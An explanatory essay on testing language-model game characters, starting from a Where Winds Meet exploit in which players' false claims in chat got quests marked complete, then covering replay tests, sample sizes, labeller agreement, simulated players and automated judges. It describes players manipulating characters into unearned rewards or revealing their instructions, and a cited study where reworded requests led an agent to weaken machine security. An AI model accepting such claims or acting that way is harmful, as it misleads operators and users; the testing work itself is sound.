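Some of the language-model characters in *Where Winds Meet* set side tasks, such as finding a lost item, and repay the player with friendship and occasional gifts. PCGamesN and GamesRadar+'s *Where Winds Meet players find a way to skip side quests* reported that players quickly found ways to get the rewards without doing the tasks. Outlook Respawn's *Where Winds Meet AI Exploit Lets Players Skip Quests* describes a character who asked a player to find her missing brothers. The player didn't look for them, but the character treated what the player typed as something that had happened in the game, and the game marked the quest as complete.

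According to the guide, each of these characters has a hidden condition, and the game awards friendship when the conversation reaches a particular outcome. The guide is unsigned, and its explanation seems to come from players' trial and error rather than from the developer, but it fits the reports.

Zhao Dali despairs of finding a wife, and the player's task is to make him believe he has a chance. The player does this entirely by talking to him, so the conversation is the right evidence that the task is done. But finding somebody's brothers happens in the game world, and the game record can show whether it took place. The error was that the game accepted a conversation as proof that the brothers had been found, which only the record could establish.

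The consequences in these cases were small. Zhao Dali's gifts include a card that adds one point of musicality, and GamingBolt's *What's the Deal With Where Winds Meet's NPC Chatbots?* notes that such characters don't affect the main story. If a character with the same fault paid in coins, it would create money every time a player claimed to have finished an errand.

### The same fault with an honest player

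The conversation can diverge from the game record even when the player isn't attacking the model. In RPGFan's *Why We Don't Want LLMs in RPGs*, Pete Leavitt describes talking politely to Zhao Dali, then trying to leave for a martial arts tournament. Zhao Dali asked what kind of tournament it was, although it was taking place ten feet away, and then wished him luck. Leavitt was telling the truth, but nothing in the replies suggests that the model had any information about the tournament, so it would probably have accepted an imaginary one just as readily.

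Suppose the ship's chandler asks a player to fetch a crate of rope from a warehouse. The player picks up a crate of sailcloth by mistake, returns and says, "I've brought your crate." If the model can check only the conversation, the chandler thanks the player and the game gives the reward. The player was not trying to cheat and may be worse off later. The quest log shows the errand as complete while the rope is still in the warehouse, so a later quest that needs the rope may never start.

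A check based on talk can also refuse a player who has earned the reward. Leavitt encouraged Zhao Dali, who replied that he would hold on to hope of a happy domestic life. That sounds like the outcome the guide describes. According to the guide, the game closes the chat once the condition is met, but this conversation went on until Leavitt quit. The hidden check may have required a stronger statement, or it may have missed this one. The guide also mentions characters who answer every goodbye with another, which keeps the chat open and blocks the reward.

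### Replaying the situation

A transcript rarely reveals what a player intended, so a tester can replay the situation with a good-faith player and check whether the error still occurs.

1. Restore the game to its state before the conversation began. If the replay starts halfway through, the hostile player's earlier messages are still in the model's input and may cause the error again.
2. Keep the facts that made the error possible. For the chandler, the errand must be unfinished and the player must say it is finished. A good-faith player who never mentions the errand can't trigger the fault, so a clean result would mean nothing.
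3. Change only the player's aims and manner. The good-faith version honestly believes that the crate is the right one and accepts a correction. The hostile version knows that it isn't and keeps pressing.
4. Run both versions many times, because the model's replies vary, and count the errors by comparing the outcome with the game record.

One precedent from outside games is *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (Shim, Song and colleagues, 2025), which gave agents the same booking and customer-service tasks with a cooperative simulated user and with four difficult ones. The difficult users asked for services that didn't exist, went off topic, lost their temper or sent incomplete messages. The researchers used 89 scenarios from one benchmark and 157 from another, ran each four times, and counted a run as successful only if the final database was exactly right. They also repeated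 any run in which the user hadn't eventually supplied all the information the agent needed. Otherwise, an agent might fail with a difficult user simply because it never learned what the user wanted.

The agents' success rates fell significantly with difficult users, and some of these users also led the agents to make up more statements. None of these users was an attacker; someone who asks for a window seat when the booking system has no seat selection, for example, is acting in good faith. The good-faith players in a replay therefore need to include impatient, vague and talkative ones as well as ideal ones. Otherwise, a tester will blame hostility for errors that ordinary difficult behaviour would also have caused.

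The next table applies the comparison to three of the chandler's errors. All the numbers are invented, and there are 400 replays for each kind of player.

| Error | Good-faith player | Hostile player | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong total for an order of four items | 48 (12%) | 52 (13%) | Inherent |
| Reads out its own instructions | 0 (0%) | 60 (15%) | Provoked |
| Pays for an unfinished errand | 8 (2%) | 160 (40%) | Both |

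The chandler gets totals wrong whoever is buying, and the one-percentage-point difference in error rate between buyers could easily be chance. It reads out its instructions only when the player pressures it. It occasionally pays for an unfinished errand when the player honestly believes the errand is done, and does so much more often under pressure.

If 400 replays produce no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 0.75%, the upper limit at 95% confidence. In a game with 100,000 such conversations a day, that would be up to 750 errors a day with players who meant no harm. An error labelled "provoked" on this evidence may therefore need relabelling after more replays.

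The jump from 2% to 40% also has a less obvious explanation. A hostile player doesn't give up after one refusal. If every claim to have finished the errand has an independent 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 25 claims succeeds is

1 − 0.98²⁵ ≈ 40%.

If the hostile player's words are no more effective than the honest player's, persistence accounts for the whole increase in errors, and the developer could achieve a lot by limiting how often a player may report the same errand. If the hostile player succeeds at the first or second attempt, a limit won't help much. Testers should therefore record how many attempts each conversation contained as well as how it ended.

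How often an error occurs with good-faith players also depends on their exact wording. In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that operate a computer for a user. Their software slightly reworded ordinary requests, then used the agent's behaviour to revise the wording and make harm more likely, while keeping every request harmless and realistic. In one example, the user wanted an account with limited privileges, and the agent weakened the login security of the whole machine. The software found wordings that led Claude 4.5 Haiku to cause harm in up to 72.5% of the operating-system test cases.

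The software was searching for wordings that would fail, so the 72.5% figure can't be read as the rate at which ordinary requests go wrong. But a real user could have typed any of those wordings. A replay with a single good-faith script may therefore miss an error that another innocent phrasing would trigger, which makes the difference between inherent and provoked errors one of degree.

Jones and colleagues exclude attacks, as MART does, but they also exclude plain mistakes, such as clicking "Delete" when the agent meant to click "Save", on the grounds that more capable models will probably stop making them. A developer can't exclude plain mistakes, because when an agent gets a total wrong, the player still pays the wrong amount.

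### What the distinction is useful for

The classification helps a studio decide who should fix an error. Wrong totals go to the programmers who handle prices. If the chandler reads out its instructions only under pressure, the people who defend the game against abuse should look at it first. If an error occurs both with and without provocation, the studio should not treat it purely as a cheating problem. Suppose that in one month 9,000 players honestly report the wrong crate and 1,000 try to cheat. At the invented rates above, the chandler pays 180 of the honest players and 400 of the cheats, so banning every cheat would still leave 180 mistaken payments.

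Inherent and provoked errors also need different tests. Testers can estimate the rate of inherent errors from a sample of realistic good-faith conversations, and that rate should hold after release if the model and the game stay the same. The rate of a provoked error depends on how many players know a method that works, which a popular post can quickly change. The methods used in *Where Winds Meet* spread from Reddit to the gaming press. For provoked errors, testers should find out whether any method works, how much effort it takes and what the player gains from it.

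Whether the player is at fault is the most delicate of these questions. The fair-play policy of Once Human (2025), another NetEase game, prohibits exploiting bugs "for gain or harassment". Penalties range from losing game features to a long-term ban, which is always the penalty for systematic exploitation. A player who brings the wrong crate by mistake has not exploited anything, even though they gain as much as a player who lies about it.

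*Where Winds Meet* has also punished cheats, but for other things. Gamepressure's *The devs suspended 5,000 accounts in Where Winds Meet* mentions cheating software, speed hacks and macros. The game's own *Anti-Cheat Enforcement Update for PvP Gameplay* (2026) covers software that gives players an unfair advantage when they fight each other. Neither mentions players who talk characters into giving rewards. Punishing those players would be awkward, because the game tells players to deceive Li Laizuo. A studio that wants to act should look for repeated false claims, since a player who reports thirty unfinished errands as finished in one evening is unlikely to be confused.

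A character's behaviour can still be wrong when the player is to blame for provoking it. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) classifies the harm that agents cause by the intent of the operator who runs the agent, rather than the person talking to it. If an outsider's text hijacks a well-meaning operator's agent, the failure is classed as unintentional, with the environment as its source. A game studio is a well-meaning operator in the same sense, and it still has to repair a quest that gives a reward for nothing, no matter who discovered the fault.

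### When one missing check explains both

A programmer might object that the comparison is a waste of time. The chandler pays both the honest player and the cheat because the engine never checks what is in the crate. One line of code that checks for the rope before releasing the reward would stop both errors, and the programmer wouldn't need to know either player's motives. Similarly, when staff talked Claude into discounts in its office shop, a firm minimum price would have limited the loss whether they were testing Claude or just hoping for a bargain.

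The objection is right about anything that the game record can settle, and the studio should add the check before it spends money on replays. Fixing the record also protects against methods that nobody has discovered yet, which teaching the model to recognise a particular trick does not.

The check does not prevent every error. As with gifts, it has to run before the character speaks, or the chandler may thank the player for the rope while the engine withholds the reward. Even with the result in the prompt, the model's reply may omit that the crate contains sailcloth. Testers can measure how often this happens by replaying the scene with a good-faith player.

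The engine also can't look up whether Zhao Dali has found hope. When the task is persuasion, the conversation is the only evidence, and some model or rule has to judge it. A stricter judgement rewards fewer players who talk nonsense to him but turns away more sincere players like Leavitt. Designers can use the two error rates from the replay to compare these effects and choose how strict the judgement should be. Since no setting will be perfect, they should also keep the reward for such tasks small, as *Where Winds Meet* does by giving a single point of musicality.

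## Turning the classification into tests

Replaying a scene with an honest player and with a hostile one is useful only if the tester can tell each time whether the character made an error. In software testing, the means of deciding this is called an oracle. The oracle for a scripted merchant is simple. When the tester clicks on a flask of lamp oil, the game must take 20 coins and hand over one flask. A scripted merchant that does this correctly once will do it correctly on every repeat.

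A chandler controlled by a language model can respond to the same request with the correct price in one run and a free lantern in the next, and either reply could take many acceptable forms. Lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls its randomness, only partly helps because, as Mian and colleagues note, small changes in context can alter the output even at temperature zero.

Kato, Yoshida and colleagues (2026), in *Software Testing Beyond Closed Worlds*, argue that open-world games cause similar trouble even without language models. Players can do more things in more orders than anyone could test. Physics simulations and chance events make identical actions end differently, and a slight change in timing can turn acceptable behaviour into a fault. Updates also keep changing the oracle, the standard for what counts as correct. Kato and colleagues draw on earlier studies and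 report no new experiment. They suggest replacing the verdict on a single run with a limit on how often a failure may occur, set according to its impact. For example, a studio might accept an unapproved gift in one out of 1,000 sales.

They also contrast games with self-driving cars, whose testers can count traffic violations. Games often have no universal rules to test against, but a shop does have rules, set by its stock, prices and steps of sale. The oracle problem is therefore milder for a merchant than for most of an open world, and it arises mainly in what the merchant says.

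Even when a tester doesn't know the right answer, they can sometimes compare two answers, a technique called metamorphic testing. For example, if two customers ask the chandler which day last week's storm struck the harbour, both should hear the same day, even if nobody recorded the correct one.

### A test plan for the ship's chandler

The plan below has one row for each of the five classes of error. It separates what code can check exactly from what a person or a second model has to judge.

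| Class | Scenario | Data to log | Exact check by code | Left to judgement | Response to a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported promise | The player haggles over a lantern and in half the runs asks for an extra | Speech, gift requests, the engine's answers, the player's bag | Each requested gift is on the permitted list and within budget | Whether the speech promises anything else | Block the gift and let the player cancel the sale |
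| Invention | The player asks for lamp oil, a real item the shop doesn't stock, an item that isn't in the game, and harbour news | Speech, item codes, stock at that moment | Each item code is in the database and in stock | Spoken claims about goods, events and rules | Refuse the offer and correct the claim |
| Numerical error | The player buys several items at a discount and changes the order while haggling | Items, quantities, every written or spoken total | The total matches a recalculation from stored prices | What "a couple of flasks" means | Correct the total and refund any overcharge |
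| Procedural error | The player only asks the price, hesitates, or changes the order after confirming | Offers, confirmations and sales, in order | Each sale follows an unused confirmation of the same goods and total | Whether a spoken reply meant yes | Cancel the sale and ask again |
| Bad deal or broken agreement | The player reserves two flasks until evening, and another customer offers double | Prices, and a ledger of who agreed to what and by when | The price respects the minimum, and the chandler meets each ledger entry on time | Whether a remark was an agreement | Reject the bad price, or restore the goods or pay compensation |

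For every run, the tester should also keep the full prompt, the model's version and settings, its raw replies, and the game record before and after. Mian and colleagues point out that restoring a conversation with a language-model character would require its memory, the conversation history and the model's random seed. Without these, the tester may be unable to reproduce a failure.

Some questions that need judgement in a live game have exact answers in a test, because the test's script fixes what the player wants before the conversation starts. If the script calls for three flasks, code can flag an order for four as wrong, even when four flasks at the stored price come to the total the chandler quoted. The script can also specify that "Sure, if it burns without smoke" isn't consent.

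The developer can change the reply format so that code can check more of the questions that would otherwise need judgement. Software can't reliably recognise every way of saying that the shop has run out of something. But if the model has to list unavailable items in a separate field, code can compare that field with the stock and catch any item wrongly listed as unavailable. The speech may still contradict the field, so somebody has to read a sample of the replies.

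A search for phrases such as "free" or "throw in" will find some lines that may contain promises but miss others, such as "I'll see you right next time." To estimate how many promises the search misses, the tester should also read a random sample of the lines it didn't flag.

Agreements take the longest to test because the chandler can break one at any time up to the deadline. The test has to advance the game's clock to the deadline and then check the ledger. If the chandler says it will set aside two flasks but the ledger has no new entry, the test can report a fault without waiting, because the engine has no agreement to enforce. This is a fault even if the flasks are still there in the evening.

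The last column needs testing too. Each scenario should continue after the failure to check that the refund arrives and the chandler doesn't repeat the refused offer.

### How many runs are enough

Suppose a fault occurs in a proportion p of runs and the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no fault in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with a clean result is the one that makes this chance 5%:

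(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If a test produces no failures in n trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Procedural Rules*, the model completed 218 sales of particular items with the best prompt and never skipped the confirmation step. Its true failure rate could still be as high as 3/218, or about 1.4%. In the advice scenario, the model skipped the step once in 274 sales with the same prompt. For one failure, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, which gives a bound of 4.7/274, or about 1.7%.

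| Failure rate to rule out | Runs needed if none fails | Runs needed if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 475 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,750 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 47,500 |
| One in a million | 3 million | 4.75 million |

The tester has to choose the number of runs in advance, because stopping once the results look good will make the character appear safer than it is.

Mian and colleagues illustrate the cost of running such characters with a game in which a million players each have 50 exchanges a day, or 50 million in total. If 1% contained an error, players would meet 500,000 errors a day. At one in a million they would still meet 50, and a studio would need three million clean runs to rule out a higher rate. Few studios could pay for that many runs for every fault. Having the engine block unconfirmed sales, and testing that code in the ordinary way, costs much less. The studio can then reserve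 the large test runs for errors in speech that no code can block.

Runs are often not fully independent, because wrong totals cluster in some conversations. A standard correction divides the number of observations by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of observations per conversation and r is the correlation between observations in the same conversation. With five totals per conversation and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 3, so 1,500 totals are equivalent to 500 independent ones.

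Repeating one request 300 times also reveals little about how an agent handles other requests. The trading study gave each of its 300 dialogues per scenario a different seed, which fixed the customer's opening line. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (Roig, 2025) similarly varied the file names and data in office tasks that three models carried out with tools. Roig read 30 runs for each model on each of ten tasks, 900 in all. Thirty runs have a 96% chance of revealing a fault that occurs one time in ten, but only a 26% chance of revealing one that occurs one time in a hundred, so they can't rule out rare faults.

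### Which failures to fix first

Kato and colleagues would rank failures by frequency and impact. In a game, it also matters whether the studio can undo the damage. A simple estimate of the lasting loss is:

lasting loss per day = failures per day × coins lost each time × share that nobody can recover

The next table applies this to 100,000 sales a day, with invented figures.

| Failure | Failures per day | Coins lost each time | Share not recoverable | Lasting loss per day |
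|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong total | 2,000 | 9 | 5% | 900 coins |
| Sale without confirmation | 500 | 54 | 10% | 2,700 coins |
| Delivery of an unapproved lantern | 200 | 60 | 75% | 9,000 coins |

Wrong totals are ten times as common as free lanterns but do a tenth of the lasting damage. The engine can calculate the right total from its log and refund the difference, but many players will have used or sold a free lantern before anyone notices the mistake.

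Some damage can't sensibly be measured in coins. If a wrongly completed errand blocks a later quest, the player could lose hours of progress by reloading an old save. The designer should list such failures separately and set a much stricter limit for them. The tester should rank them by the upper bound on their failure rate, since a fault that never appeared in 300 runs could still affect one player in a hundred.

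### When to run the tests again

Any change to the prompt is a reason to retest, even one meant as an improvement. For example, one such instruction reduced the share of sales that the trading merchant properly confirmed from 92.0% to 76.6%. Testing about 85 sales under each prompt would usually be enough to detect a drop that large, but detecting a rise in errors from 1% to 3% would take roughly 770 conversations per version. A studio could therefore run a short test after every edit and the full plan before each release.

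Retesting is also needed after a change to the stock list, the shop's rules, the reply format, the language of the game or the model. None of the papers that Mian and colleagues reviewed deals with what happens when a provider updates or retires the underlying model, and two of the *Minecraft* systems they reviewed depend on versions that are no longer available. A studio that rents its model should run the full plan on the replacement while the old version is still available, using the same seeds for both to compare them on the same opening requests.

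When a test's results vary, people are also tempted to rerun it after a failure until it passes. If a character passes a test half the time, three attempts give it an 87.5% chance of passing at least once. Kato and colleagues cite research in which developers of machine-learning software often loosened the pass mark to cope with such tests. The studio should set the pass mark before the run and count every attempt.

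A failure that a tester has fixed should stay in the test plan as its own scenario. This scenario also needs many runs, because one correct reply after the fix is weak evidence that the fix worked.

### When testers disagree about a label

The judgement column is only as reliable as the people who fill it in. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure of agreement between two labellers, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance:

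κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two testers each mark 10 lines out of 1,000 as inventions, and five of these are the same lines. They agree on 99% of all lines, chance would give 98.02%, and kappa is about 0.49. If they marked entirely different lines, they would still agree on 98%, but kappa would be about −0.01. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, reports negative kappas for rare violations and attributes them largely to this effect. Such a score still matters, because in the second case the testers don't agree on a single invention. A test report should therefore give the number of lines that both testers marked alongside kappa.

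People agree much better on whether something is wrong than on what kind of error it is. In *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, Beesetty (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 examine twelve models' answers to school mathematics problems in eleven languages. One error category was for answers in which the model notices a necessary detail and then drops or misuses it. Native speakers who read 179 of the answers agreed almost perfectly with Sonnet 5 on which were correct (κ = 0.932), but hardly better than chance on which wrong answers belonged in that category (κ = 0.093).

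People can apply the category fairly consistently, since a second group of native speakers agreed fairly well with the first (κ = 0.659). Most of the trouble came from the instructions. When Sonnet 5 received the same definition, example and question as the humans, its agreement with the second group rose from 0.147 to 0.636.

Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026) had a similar experience in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, which classifies 65 types of failure in software agents. In a pilot, agreement was only about 0.3 to 0.4. They then wrote clearer rules for borderline cases, such as blaming the agent if it sends wrong details to an outside service but not if the service is down. A second person later labelled a sample independently. Agreement with the original labels on the type of failure was 0.65 for cases from the code-sharing site GitHub and 0.72 for cases from research papers. The pilot and the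 later check weren't a controlled comparison, so the rules may not explain the whole improvement.

For the chandler, the most useful rules would distinguish harmless colour from invention, and small talk from a promise. For example, "I'll see what I can do about a lantern" might count as a promise if a reasonable player would come back for the lantern. Whatever rules the studio chooses, two testers should label the same sample before anyone reports a rate.

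Testers also have to report agreement for each class, since a good average can hide poor agreement on one of them. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three people labelled 536 failures of multi-agent systems. They agreed well on the kind of step at which the failure occurred (κ = 0.811) but poorly on whether it involved repeated or stalled progress (κ = 0.374). Long lists make labelling harder. In *BenchTrace* (2026), agreement between two AI labellers ranged from 0.23 to 0.64 across six tasks and was noticeably lower on two tasks with more complex lists of failures. That is a reason to keep the chandler's list to five classes and add detail in a comment.

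Some disagreements arise because testers have to choose one label for an error that fits several. Half of the failures in Beesetty's data fitted more than one category, and the software assigned whichever it checked first. One category's share of failures ranged from 26.4% to 76.4%, depending on the order of the checks. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) avoids this by allowing several labels for one failure.

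Testers also need a label for cases they can't decide. *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), a study of tutoring conversations, treats "Not Applicable" as a regular label, because recognising that a transcript contains too little evidence is itself a judgement. Without such a label, testers have to guess, and their guesses are counted in the error rates.

Disagreement can reveal a fault in the test. Sonnet 5 and the native speakers disagreed most about two problems in Bengali and Chinese. Beesetty checked them and found that both translations lacked a necessary clause, so the models were solving a different problem from the one the answer key assumed. All twelve models scored zero on those problems in both languages. The same could happen in a translated game. If the Bengali prompt lost the words "for three or more" from the discount rule, the chandler would give 10% off a single flask, and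 the tester would record an error by the model even though it had followed its instructions.

### Errors outside the five classes

Testers can agree closely on a classification that suits one kind of system, yet it can miss most of the failures in another. MAST, an earlier classification, lists 14 ways in which teams of language-model agents fail. It was derived from 150 records of agents at work, and *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026) reports an agreement of 0.88. But when Li and colleagues compared MAST with their own list, 63% of their 1,196 failures from GitHub belonged to types with no counterpart in MAST. In a direct check of 50 failures, the share was 78%. MAST concentrates on how agents work together, while many of the GitHub failures involved outside tools and services.

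Li and colleagues tested their list by freezing it and applying it to 69 failures from later studies, and all but one fitted. This is a good method for a studio to copy, although the list includes general categories for poorly documented cases, which make a fit easier. The chandler's testers could freeze the five classes, add the label "other", and count how often they need it in a new batch of conversations.

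The "other" label helps only if somebody reads conversations that have passed every check. Roig read the records without a prepared list and noted patterns as they appeared, including that a model that can't find what the user asked for may substitute something similar. In the harbour shop, a player might ask for whale oil, and the chandler might reply, "One flask of oil, 20 coins. Shall I pack it?" and hand over lamp oil when the player says yes. Lamp oil is in stock, the price is right and the player has confirmed, so the sale passes every exact check in the table. The tester can catch this by adding a check that compares the item sold with the item in the customer's script.

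## Simulated players and automated judges

A test plan that calls for 300 or 3,000 conversations can't rely on people to hold them. The usual solution is a simulated player, like the customers in MART and the trading experiments, with another model judging whatever code can't check. This makes large tests cheap, but the customer and the judge are language models too, and their errors can hide the chandler's or be mistaken for them.

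### Instructions for a simulated customer

The instructions have to settle what the customer wants, what it knows, how it behaves and when it stops. One customer for the chandler might look like this:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Goal | Buy three flasks of lamp oil for at most 60 coins |
| Knowledge | Where the shop is, but not its prices or discounts |
| Personality | Impatient, writes short messages |
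| Stopping rule | Leaves after buying the oil, after a firm refusal or after eight messages |
| Seed | 417 |

A seed is a number that starts a random number generator, so the same seed always gives the same random choices. Here it would fix the chandler's stock and the customer's opening line. It doesn't fix the models' replies, so two runs with the same seed start the same way but may then diverge.

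The stopping rule can change the results considerably. An impatient customer may leave before the chandler can get a discount wrong, while one that never gives up provokes errors that most players would never see. In *How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent*, Alexandre Maiorano describes an early setting for impatient users that produced a give-up rate of 52%. Maiorano considered this unrealistic and adjusted the setting.

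A simulated player's personality also affects the results. *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?* (2025) compared seven personas, including a selfish bargainer and a neutral baseline, in a buying and selling game. The persona affected the final price, the share of successful deals and the amount of conflict. A studio should therefore report error rates separately for each personality, because the overall rate depends on how many customers of each kind it simulates.

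The customer should also run on a different model from the merchant. Kim and colleagues did this in MART so that the two wouldn't reason alike, and set the customer's temperature to 1.0 to imitate the variety of real shoppers.

### Testing a chat agent in three layers

Maiorano's framework, published in August 2026, tests a company's chat assistant in three ways:

- **A question bank.** The assistant answers up to 138 prepared questions, and a judge grades each answer separately. If a question has a numerical answer in the database, code extracts the number from the reply and compares the two.
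- **Random follow-ups.** A model continues from an opening question by asking for a comparison, challenging the answer or changing the subject, for two to four turns in all.
- **Simulated users with goals.** Each user wants to find something out, get something done, do both in turn, compare options or solve a problem. It is sceptical, curious, impatient, thorough or friendly. The conversation ends when the user reaches its goal, gives up or runs out of turns.

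The simulated users exposed faults that single questions can't. In one scenario, a user asks which option has the highest score and then tells the assistant to apply it. The assistant names the right option but, instead of applying it, replies that the user can configure it in the settings. This happened in three of the 13 scenarios that combined a question with an action. In a game, a chandler with the same fault would quote the right price for oil but not hand it over.

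Maiorano also reports almost no correlation between scores from the question bank and scores from the simulated users. This is weaker evidence because it is unclear how the analysis paired 116 questions with 108 scenarios, and arbitrary pairs would show almost no correlation whether or not the two methods' results were related.

Averages can mislead when scores are split between extremes. Of the 15 conversations with random follow-ups, ten scored 5 out of 5 and four scored 0, so the average of 3.6 describes neither group. A developer would learn more from the share of conversations that scored 0.

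The framework's list of failures originally had five types: invented information, leaked code, slow replies, lost context and requests sent to the wrong part of the system. Maiorano added five more after the early rounds: pursuing the wrong goal, generic answers, failed actions, failed research and simulated users who act out of character.

In the final test of 108 scenarios, the judge and the automatic checks recorded 224 failures (one conversation can have several). The five types added to the original list accounted for 151 of them (67%), so a team using only the original list would have missed or mislabelled most failures. Pursuing the wrong goal made up 31% of all failures and generic answers 24%, while invented information appeared only twice.

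The simulated users reached their goals in 77% of these scenarios, and 70% of the conversations met the judge's overall standard. The test took 12 minutes and cost $0.17. Maiorano estimates that two human evaluators would have cost $1,080.

According to the paper, fixes suggested by the tests raised the pass rate from about 57% to 70% over 21 tests. But the team ran nine of those tests on the same day, and their pass rates also ranged from 57% to 70%, with the two extremes being the last two results listed. The software was changing too, so nobody can tell how much of the rise was due to chance. A studio can measure the effect of chance by testing one unchanged version several times before comparing it with another.

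### Agents that play the whole game

A simulated customer tests only the conversation, so checking whether a player can reach the shop, buy the rope and finish the quest requires an agent that plays the game. In *Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting*, Maniar and Banatt (2026) describe an agent they built at Riot Games from ordinary language models and tools for walking, talking, trading and fighting. They tested it in an unpublished fantasy game, so the models couldn't have learned the solutions from the internet. With the small model GPT-5.6 Luna and an invincible character, the agent completed the game at a median cost of $0.69.

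To measure how well such agents find bugs, Maniar and Banatt prepared 48 quests, each in a clean version and a version with a planted bug. Some bugs let the player destroy an item needed later. Others made the directions wrong or cut an item's drop rate from half of all enemies to one in 200. The agent couldn't see the game's code. When something seemed wrong, it reported what it had expected and what had happened.

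GPT-6.1 Sol then judged each report. It could read the code, the list of planted bugs and a record of everything the agent had done. It also accepted real bugs that nobody had planted. Some of the counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Playtester | Planted bugs found, of 48 | Other bugs found | Reports | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 21 (43.8%) | 3 | 36 | 3 (8.3%) |
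| GPT-6.1 Sol | 26 (54.2%) | 10 | 74 | 2 (2.7%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 31 (64.6%) | 11 | 67 | 0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 31 (64.6%) | 10 | 56 | 6 (10.7%) |

A developer can take almost every report seriously, but even the best agents missed 17 of the 48 planted bugs, so a playthrough without reports is poor evidence that a quest works. The differences between models are less certain, because Luna and Sol had 30 minutes per quest while the other two had 45, and because Sol judged all the reports, including its own.

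Planting bugs is also a useful way to check the tests for a shop. The developer could change one price in the chandler's prompt or disable the confirmation check, then see whether the test catches the error. Ordinary test runs can't show what share of errors the test catches, because nobody knows how many errors those runs contain.

The agent plays through commands such as "talk to this character" rather than mouse clicks, so it would not detect a confirmation button hidden behind another window. A person still has to check that the on-screen interface works.

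### Reaching more of the game

An agent can find a bug only if it reaches the situation where the bug occurs. Testers call the share of situations reached "coverage". *Leveraging LLM Agents for Automated Video Game Testing* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) measured coverage for TITAN, an agent that ran on GPT-4o in two commercial online role-playing games. TITAN keeps a record of what it has tried, and after 20 actions without progress it stops to consider what went wrong and whether it has found a bug.

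TITAN succeeded in 95% of attempts across 20 tasks, and professional testers succeeded in all of theirs. But TITAN reached 72% of the distinct situations in one game and 74% in the other, while the professionals reached 27% and 41%. In the first game, TITAN found nine bugs and the professionals found two. For example, players could hand over one item with an on-screen button or through the inventory, and the game froze only when they used the button. For the same reason, a shop that accepts both a spoken yes and a button press needs tests of both.

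About 30% of TITAN's alarms were false, mostly because its simplified description of the game was inaccurate. The testers were also trying to finish their tasks efficiently, so their low coverage is weak evidence of what they could find if they looked for problems.

*MIMIC* (Chen, Habchi and Wei, 2025) gives agents different styles of play to widen coverage. Its seven personalities emphasise achievement, adrenaline, aggression, caution, completion, curiosity and efficiency. When asked to obtain a diamond in *Minecraft*, the aggressive agent spent over a fifth of its actions on combat, while the cautious one avoided fighting and made torches before mining.

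In *Shattered Pixel Dungeon*, a large game with random maps, the researchers gave every tester the same list of seeds. They counted combinations of an action, the objects involved and the character's condition, such as throwing a stone at a door while carrying a potion. MIMIC covered 0.188% of 11.3 million combinations in four-hour sessions, compared with 0.075% for a version without personalities or memory. Because the researchers removed both features together, the gain can't be credited to personality alone. The two versions ran almost the same share of the game's code.

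Human players covered 1.646% of the combinations, nearly nine times as much as MIMIC. They had four hours to play through a large dungeon, whereas the humans compared with TITAN had specific tasks to finish. This difference may explain why humans did better than MIMIC but worse than TITAN. Coverage also doesn't guarantee detection. Chen and colleagues report that MIMIC can run into a bug, fail to recognise it and keep repeating the failed task.

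### When the simulated player is fooled

MART's simulated customer accepted the imaginary cloak, and a sale like that can count as a success in the merchant's agreement rate. The merchant, the smallest prompted model, reached agreement in 296 of 327 negotiations (90.5%). If 20 of those sales had been for imaginary goods, its rate of valid sales would have been 84.4%.

A human player would have opened their bag and found no cloak, but MART's simulated customer could see only the conversation. In a test connected to a game, the engine can show the simulated player what is actually in its bag and purse after each sale. The test should still use the game record, not the customer's opinion, to decide whether the sale succeeded. Maniar and Banatt apply this rule to quests, counting a quest as complete only when the engine has recorded it as complete.

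In Maiorano's framework, the simulated user rates its own progress with every message, and the judge is told to give a high score for goal achievement if that progress was "complete". The judge can therefore pass a conversation because the user wrongly concluded that it had received something.

The simulated user can also cause failures. In 21 of the 224 failures Maiorano reported, the simulated user acted out of character. A studio should count such cases separately and repeat the conversations, or its programmers will look for a nonexistent fault in the merchant.

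Simulated customers can also be too agreeable, like those in the SayBerryGames experiments, who accepted nearly every final offer. Adding more personalities makes the customers more varied but not necessarily more realistic, and Chen and colleagues did not check theirs against real players. A studio with a released game can compare its simulated customers with the players in its chat logs, for example on how often they haggle, change an order or leave without buying.

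### Checking the judge against people

Before trusting a judge, a developer has to compare its verdicts with human ones. For Maiorano's question bank, two people and the judge graded the same 60 answers:

| Comparison | Agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1 and person 2 | 83.3% | 0.359 |
| Judge and person 1 | 80.0% | 0.444 |
| Judge and person 2 | 73.3% | 0.149 |

The judge did about as well as a third person might have, but the two people agreed too weakly with each other to provide a firm standard, so the grading rules need improving before the judge does.

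The judge that graded the simulated users was not checked in this way. Maiorano argues that the judge was reliable because developers confirmed each type of failure it identified before they fixed anything. That is some evidence against false alarms, but it can't reveal failures the judge missed.

Both kinds of mistake matter, especially when errors are rare. Suppose the chandler makes an unsupported promise in 20 of 1,000 conversations. A judge catches 16 of these and wrongly flags 3% of the other 980, or about 29. It flags 45 conversations in total, so the apparent error rate is 4.5% instead of 2%, and nearly two-thirds of the flags are wrong. If the developer knows how often the judge makes each mistake, a formula corrects the rate:

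true rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

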